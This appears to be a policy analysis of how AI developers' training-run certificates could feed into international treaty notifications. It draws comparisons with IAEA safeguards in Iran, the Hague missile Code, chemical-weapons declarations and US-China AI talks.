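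Throughout 2024 the agency repeated in its reports that the modified code was a legal obligation Iran could not suspend, while Iran repeated its own position and continued not to apply the code. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors had been about to check the plant's design, but the agency cancelled the visit.

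If Iran had already built the Isfahan plant when it declared it, the declaration was late under the modified code but possibly on time under the original. Hardly anyone now argues about this, because access is the more urgent problem. By the end of June 2025 the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. According to a report by the IAEA (2025), from 13 June the agency received no accounts of nuclear material or updated design information, and could enter only one of the facilities it safeguards, the Bushehr power plant.

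Iran and the IAEA agreed that autumn on a process for resuming inspections. Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November, after the agency's board urged it to apply safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency asked again to examine the design of the Isfahan plant.

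In November, the IAEA was still waiting for access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) adds that inspectors had not even verified its exact location. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim of the attacks, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV.

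Iran built the Qom plant without declaring it, but inspectors entered it within five weeks of the announcement and monitored it for years. Iran declared the Isfahan plant, but 17 months later nobody from the agency had seen inside it. At Halden, a signed certificate for HM-7 would provide as little assurance as the Isfahan declaration if the company's government then refused to admit inspectors to the data center.

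Gaps in inspection are also hard to make up for. The IAEA sets targets for how often to check different materials, and PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* gives the normal interval for Iran's highly enriched uranium as one month. In an earlier report, the IAEA (2026) warned that the longer it could not check the declared stocks, the greater the risk that it could not give assurance about them. Inspectors can still count uranium after a gap if nobody has moved it. But if they missed three months at a data center, they could find every chip in place and still not know what the chips had been used for, unless someone had kept reliable logs.

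### Missile launches and the Hague Code of Conduct

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation comes closest to combining a certificate for each run with a yearly report. More than 140 states have subscribed to it. Before each launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket, a subscribing state should notify the others of the vehicle's general class, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Each year it should also describe its missile and space-launch policies and give the number and class of vehicles it launched in the previous year.

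The yearly total provides a check on the launch notices. If a state sent notices for six launches and later reports eight, it forgot or withheld two notices. Officials could compare Halden's certificates with its attestation in the same way. But the same government submits both missile filings, so it can hide a launch by leaving it out of both.

Most subscribing states have no missiles or space rockets, so for them the yearly declaration is a formality that officials easily forget. The Code now offers a simplified form for states with nothing to report. This should raise the number of declarations, since their officials no longer have to write a policy statement. The form's effect is hard to measure because subscribing states share the declarations only with each other, and successive chairs of the Code have also pressed members to file. Many members still skip the declaration in some years.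 An AI treaty could offer a similar form to companies with few chips.

The Code is a political commitment with no inspectors and no penalties. Austria circulates the documents but does not check them. Members have sometimes ignored the duty to give notice. The United States sent no launch notices under the Code until 2010, when it began sending them for most of its long-range missile tests and for many space launches. Russia suspended its own notices in 2008, complaining that others were not doing their part.

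China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed outside the global system, including several of the countries whose missile tests most worry their neighbors. Some of them give notice under bilateral agreements instead. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to warn each other at least three days before testing a ballistic missile, and China and Russia have had a notification agreement since 2009. Rivals can evidently exchange advance notices without joining a global system or having much trust in each other.

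Countries have a selfish reason to give notice before they launch a missile, because a country that detects an unexpected one may think it is under attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, after notifying Russia on time. The notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible attack, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase that he would have used to order a nuclear strike. An AI authority could similarly mistake a registered training run for an unregistered one if it kept its register in one office and its power readings in another.

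An AI developer gains much less from giving notice than a state does from announcing a missile launch, because an unexplained rise in Halden's electricity use won't provoke a missile strike. The nearest equivalent risk is a mistaken shutdown. If officials often halted runs that they could not match to a certificate, honest companies would have a similar reason to file. Without that threat, an AI treaty has to rely more on penalties than the missile agreements do.

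### What outsiders can see

These systems depend heavily on what other countries can observe without permission. A rocket engine is so hot that early-warning satellites detect it almost immediately. The United States therefore does not need an inspector in North Korea to know that a launch took place without notice. Training runs are very different:

| Activity | Visible from outside | Time to act | Evidence that remains |
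|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | The launch itself | Minutes | Tracking data and debris |
| Enrichment plant | Digging, construction and traffic | Years | Uranium particles |
| Chemical plant | The buildings, but seldom the product | Weeks or longer | Chemical traces |
| Training run | The data center and its power supply | Days to months | Weights, logs and witnesses |

The chemical industry is the best comparison for AI. A satellite image shows that a chemical plant exists but little about which chemicals it handles, and many plants can switch between products. Officials therefore need both a declaration and access to the site. Data centers are similar because the same chips can serve customers and train a model on the same day.

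Chemical and nuclear inspectors, though, can check records and declarations against physical evidence. Scheduled chemicals leave traces in equipment that an inspector can collect with a swab, and enrichment leaves tiny particles of uranium on surfaces. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% that Iran had declared. Iran attributed the difference to an unintended fluctuation. A chip keeps no such trace of the model it trained last month. The weights and logs may survive, but the company controls them and can delete them or move a copy abroad in minutes. Attestation about training therefore needs records that the company cannot secretly alter.

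Even physical sites are not fully visible. At Isfahan, the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency could count the vehicles but not see what they carried. A power meter gives officials similarly limited information about a data center, and experiments by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a careful developer can obscure it further.

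The difference in speed matters just as much. Iran needed years to build the plant near Qom, so a rule that moved the declaration from the end of construction to the beginning gave other governments years to respond. A training run may last only a week. Moving the declaration deadline from the start of the run to the day the company decides to train might gain a month or two, and only if the company planned that far ahead.

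Code 3.1 transfers best to the data centers themselves. A site for 100,000 chips takes many months to build and needs a large power supply, so governments could require the owner to declare it as soon as the owner decides to build, and could use satellites to look for undeclared sites. Inspectors would then know a site's capacity before its first training run. The rule would be less useful against Halden's subsidiary, which rented space in an existing data center, so there was no new construction for satellites to detect.

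## How would a developer's filing fit with a state's treaty notifications?

A treaty binds the states that join it, not individuals such as Halden's chief technology officer. In most countries, a prosecutor could charge the officer with breaking the national law that implements the treaty, but not with breaking the treaty itself. The government also depends on that law to learn about training runs so that it can give notice of them under the treaty.

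MIRI's draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires each state to report its own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction", but leaves the state to decide how to learn about them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes a little further by requiring its members to make the banned activities crimes under their own law and set up a national authority to deal with the treaty body. For AI, a national law would have to specify who files and when, set penalties for late or false certificates, and let officials halt a run. It would also have to let officials share a company's secrets with a foreign organization, which confidentiality laws might otherwise forbid.

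### From the company to the other member states

Singapore Customs' *Declarations*, a guide for companies with chemical licenses, describes a working system that has both company filings and state declarations under a treaty. Under Singapore's Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act, the company is responsible for filing complete and accurate declarations on time. It emails the forms and supporting documents to the national authority, and Singapore makes its own declarations to the OPCW, the treaty body. The OPCW shares the annual declarations with other member states, which must keep them confidential.

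Singapore sets each company deadline some time before the state's own deadline under the Convention:

| Filing | Company's deadline | State's deadline | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, Schedule 1 | 15 August | 3 October | 49 |
| Forecast, Schedules 2 and 3 | 15 September | 2 November | 48 |
| Newly planned activity, Schedule 1 | 200 days before | 180 days before | 20 |
| Newly planned activity, Schedules 2 and 3 | 20 days before | 5 days before | 15 |
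| Import or export, Schedule 1 | 45 days before | 30 days before | 15 |
| Record of the past year | 31 January | 31 March | 59 |

Officials therefore have about seven weeks to prepare the forecasts and two months for the records, but only two or three weeks for anything that comes up during the year. They presumably spend much of that time collecting missing forms and correcting mistakes.

Singapore also requires some things that the Convention does not. A company must tell the authority 14 days before it transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another company inside Singapore, although the Convention requires advance notice only of transfers between countries. An AI authority could likewise ask developers to report runs at half the treaty's threshold, so that it would already know about a run that later grew past the threshold.

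### Fifteen days plus thirty

Suppose the national authority has 15 days to check a certificate, as Singapore's has for most newly planned activities, and the treaty body has 30. Halden filed its certificate for HM-7 on 8 February 2027 and wanted to start on 1 March:

| | One review after the other | Both reviews at once |
|---|---|---|
| National authority finishes | 23 February | 23 February |
| Treaty body finishes | 25 March | 10 March |
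| Delay to HM-7 | 24 days | 9 days |
| Latest filing date for a 1 March start | 15 January | 30 January |

The extra 15 days would cost Halden up to $30 million in idle chips at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, but nothing if Halden filed by 15 January.

Simultaneous reviews save time, but the treaty body has to work from filings that nobody has checked. Suppose the national authority notices on day 12 that Halden calculated its compute with the wrong number format, and the company sends a correction on day 14. If the correction restarts the treaty body's 30 days, the answer comes on day 44, one day earlier than with consecutive reviews. Only a substantial change to the site, the dates or the compute budget should restart the 30 days. Foreign officials would also learn about runs that Halden's own government later refused, which the company might mind more than the wait.

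As a compromise, the national authority could forward a one-page notice on the day a certificate arrives, and the checked file by day 15. The treaty body would still have 15 days with the full file, which is plenty of time to check the arithmetic, dates and site, but probably too short for a thorough review of the training code. Consecutive reviews may therefore be worth the delay for the largest runs.

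The national filing deadline has to allow for whichever arrangement negotiators choose. If a treaty requires states to give notice 30 days before a run starts, and officials need 15 days before they can give that notice, national law should make the developer file at least 45 days before the start.

### When the company complies and its government doesn't

The EU's two-week rule could put a government in breach of such a treaty. Suppose Halden's country has copied the rule, so that a developer must notify the government within two weeks of estimating that a run will pass the threshold. Halden finishes its estimate on 28 February, starts training the next day and sends its notice on 14 March. It has obeyed the only law that applies to it. But its government had to notify the treaty body by 30 January, before Halden had finished the estimate. The government was therefore in breach by the time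 training began, and nobody had been required to warn its officials.

The government couldn't use its own legislation as an excuse, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not let a state use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A more lenient treaty might not help much. If it gave states two weeks from the start of a run to notify the treaty body, the government would have until 15 March, one day after it heard from Halden.

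In the EU, developers notify the Commission, but the members of a treaty would presumably include the individual countries. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for handling this, because the Commission already collects accounts of nuclear material from operators in the EU and passes them to the IAEA.

### Whose approval counts, and who answers for a wrong budget?

If a government's approval were binding on the treaty body, the treaty body could only register the training run. Governments would like that arrangement, but a government whose leading company is racing a foreign rival has a reason to approve every run. If the treaty body alone decided, a government would have to let a company train even when the government objected, for example because the data center had poor security.

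Requiring consent from both the home government and the treaty body is safer. The home government could then refuse for any reason its own law allows, and the treaty body only for reasons listed in the treaty. Without such a list, rival governments could use their seats on the treaty body to hold up each other's companies. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* specifies one reason, that officials did not get enough access to the training data. It would also let two thirds of the treaty body's Executive Council make exceptions for whole categories of work, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, so officials would not have to argue about each of those runs separately.

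A wrong compute budget is a different problem because both the company and the government have vouched for it. Halden certified 8 × 10^25 FLOP for HM-10 but used 1.3 × 10^26. The officer and the company answer to national courts, but the government also reported the lower figure to the treaty body. Treating any wrong figure as a breach by the state would give officials who discovered the overrun in July a reason to keep quiet, but if the state were never responsible, a government could help a favored company understate its runs.

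A sensible rule would hold the state responsible for what its officials knew, or could have found in records that the treaty requires them to keep. The state would also have to correct an error within perhaps a week of discovering it. If an official typed 10^25 instead of 10^26 when forwarding the file, only the state would be responsible. The treaty body should receive a copy of the signed certificate along with the government's summary, so that it can tell who introduced an error.

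### Runs in several countries, or on rented foreign chips

Suppose Halden trains HM-11 in two data centers, one at home and one abroad, and each does 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the treaty's threshold, but if each government counts only the compute on its own territory, neither has anything to report. The threshold therefore has to apply to the whole run. Only the developer is sure to know the run's total compute, so the developer's home state should file the certificate.

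But the home state can't send inspectors into a foreign data center or order the operator to switch it off. The host country, where the chips are, can do both, so it needs to be involved too. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this well for Schedule 1 chemicals, since the sending and receiving countries both notify the OPCW of a transfer and it can compare the notices. For HM-11, the home state would send the full certificate, and the host would send a short notice with the site and its share of the work, about 4.2 million chip-hours. Both would use the same run number so the treaty body wouldn't count the compute twice.

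The national reviews should happen at the same time. If they happened one after another, a training run spread over four countries would spend 60 days with national authorities before the treaty body saw it. If only one of the countries belongs to the treaty, that country should file alone, whether it is the home or the host country. "Home" also needs a definition, and the best candidate is the country of the company that decides on the training run. Otherwise, a developer could choose its regulator by setting up a subsidiary to rent the chips.

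On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese developer that declared a run on such chips might show Washington which supplier to cut off. A treaty that included both the US and China would need to forbid members from using filings to enforce export controls. Without that rule, developers would have a strong reason to hide the runs that are hardest for their home governments to inspect.

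### Amendments, and orders in the other direction

An amended certificate could follow the same route as the original, but the two consecutive reviews take 45 days, which is far too long once a run has started. In the case of HM-10, the officer learned on 20 June 2028 that the researchers wanted to go on training, and the certified budget ran out on 17 July. If Halden had applied on 20 June, it would have had its answer on 4 August, and the chips would have stood idle for 18 days at a cost of about $36 million. If the reviews were limited to three days for the national authority and seven for the treaty body, Halden would have had its answer by the end of June.

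Singapore lets companies report newly planned activity on the same forms as the annual forecast, which makes amendments easy to prepare. Halden could similarly resubmit its certificate with the changed lines marked, so officials would need to review only those lines.

MIRI's draft lets the treaty body order a pause, but Halden has no legal duty to obey a foreign organization unless national law creates one. If a government took two days to issue its own order, a seven-day training run would be more than a quarter finished by then. National law should make the treaty body's order binding as soon as the company receives it, and let the government dispute it afterwards.

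### Government and military runs

An officer's certificate works because the officer fears prosecution by the government. When a defense ministry trains a model for itself, the government would have to prosecute its own official for a false certificate, which the official may have signed on a minister's orders. Other countries would get little assurance from that signature and would have to rely more on inspections.

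Many governments would prefer to leave military runs out altogether. Nuclear safeguards contain a similar but partial exemption. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine reactor fuel. But a model's weights are easier to put to other uses than fuel inside a submarine, because they are easy to copy. If a ministry commissioned HM-7 under a military exemption, Halden could sell the same model to the public a week after training ended.

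MIRI's draft covers a state's own training runs, which seems right for any treaty that limits training. Military filings could be less detailed, listing the compute, dates and site but not the training data or purpose. Inspectors could then check the chip-hours without learning what the model was for.

The United States and China have discussed military AI, but not this question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement concerns how armed forces use a model, not how anyone trains it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

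### What should other governments see?

The facts that make a notice useful for verification are also useful to a competitor. If a rival government learned in February that Halden would be training a model with 10^26 FLOP at a named site until June, it could compare the notice with its satellite images. It could also tell its own companies when to expect a competing product, and its spies where to look for the weights.

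Delaying the notice protects Halden but weakens the check. If the treaty body told other governments about HM-7 30 days after the start, they would have 66 days left to act. With the same delay, they would hear about a one-week run more than three weeks after it ended.

Adding runs together hides even more. Suppose Halden's government announces only that its companies will carry out three large runs this quarter, totaling 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A foreign government that sees a 50-megawatt data center working at full power can't tell from the total whether it is seeing one of the three runs or an undeclared fourth. It needs each run's site, dates and compute budget to match what it sees with a declaration. It does not need the purpose, training data or security arrangements, so those could stay with the home government and, where necessary, the treaty body.

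The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further towards secrecy. Its treaty body tells other states nothing about a declared run unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every member enough information to judge for itself. The alternative is for states to notify each other directly, as India and Pakistan do before missile tests:

| | Treaty body keeps filings secret | States notify each other |
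|---|---|---|
| Do rivals learn about lawful runs? | No | Yes |
| Can a state compare filings with its own intelligence? | Only through the treaty body | Yes, immediately |
| Who checks the filing? | Treaty body | The state that receives it |
| Who takes part? | All members | Only the states in the arrangement |

Secrecy makes the filings hard to check against the best evidence, because the treaty body has no spies or satellites of its own and the governments that have them can't see the filings. A government could ask the treaty body whether a declared run covers a particular site, but the question would reveal what it was watching. The full text of MIRI's later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the United States and China each verifying compliance for themselves, which helps explain why it gives both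 of them information about declared runs.

Direct notice is a confidence-building measure, a step states take to make their behavior more predictable to each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts such measures with domestic AI rules, which govern relations between companies and consumers. Two rival states could start exchanging notices without waiting for a new international organization, but each would have to accept the other's word or find its own way to check it.

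Halden's government could also use cryptography to commit to a filing without showing it. Before the run, the government combines Halden's certificate with a long random number, computes a digital fingerprint of the result, and gives other governments only the fingerprint. If one of them later asks about the site, Halden's government reveals the certificate and the number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the certificate has not changed. A dishonest government could deposit fingerprints of dozens of fictional certificates and reveal whichever one fitted. It should therefore have to reveal all the certificates after the end of the year and explain any run that never took place. The method would not help with a run that was never filed, but the lack of a matching certificate would give other states a reason to demand an inspection.

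### What annual attestations could feed

A government could use its companies' annual attestations to write a yearly declaration for the treaty body. Halden's attestation is due on 31 January, which is also Singapore's deadline for companies to report their past chemical activity. If the treaty also copied the OPCW's deadline, officials would have two months to add up the figures. They could declare the number of large runs, the total compute, and how many companies had filed nil declarations. The treaty body could compare the declaration with the certificates it had received during the year. A state that collected only certificates would have no signed statements to show that its declaration was complete.

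Singapore's system lets companies start submitting their records for the year on 1 December, a month before the year ends, which would be unsafe for AI. Chemical plants the size of Dow's rarely change their operations in December, but the largest data center of December 2025 could have completed four runs the size of HM-7 that month. An officer should not be able to sign an attestation until the period it covers has ended.

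A government can't use attestations to give advance notice of training runs, because each attestation covers a period that has already ended. If a treaty required notice before each large run and a country's law required only attestations, the government would break the treaty whenever a company started such a run without voluntarily telling it beforehand. The government could also require companies to submit a yearly forecast, as Singapore does for chemicals, but it would still need another filing for any run that a company decided on after submitting its forecast.

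### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have not agreed to notify each other of AI training runs. Their presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) notes that he did not explain how it would work.

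After Xi's state visit later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count and what kinds of notifications each side would give (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that in October Bessent was still describing a process for when something goes wrong. By 11 November he could give neither a start date nor a procedure for handling alerts, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026).

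HM-7 was a large run that ended without an accident, so nobody would have reported it through this channel. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by Lim and Kok, expects the channel to need named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, none of which requires the two sides to trust each other first. Officials could also use those contacts to exchange a short form before each planned run. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

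An exchange of training notices would also need officials in both capitals who can understand a compute budget. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the two countries' May 2024 AI meeting in Geneva a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the end of those talks mainly on generalist diplomats and security staff, who had neither the technical capacity nor the authority to deal with frontier models. The two accounts disagree about the American team.

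Recent proposals for the dialogue also leave out training notices. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, based on the two countries' existing talks on military safety at sea. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes five results for the September meeting, including an emergency line, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to slow development. The working group could discuss advance notice of training runs, but the proposal does not ask for it. The closest published plan is still MIRI's suggestion that the two countries begin by notifying each other before major runs.

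Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed there to exchange notices of training runs, Washington would have trouble complying. According to Brown, Bessent told the news site Axios that the government's reviews of AI models are voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls them a secret licensing system in practice, but its examples are all restrictions on releasing finished models. Before the September talks, Chinese state television demanded that the United States prove any rules work equally well against its own companies. A law requiring American developers to file before training would be a good start.
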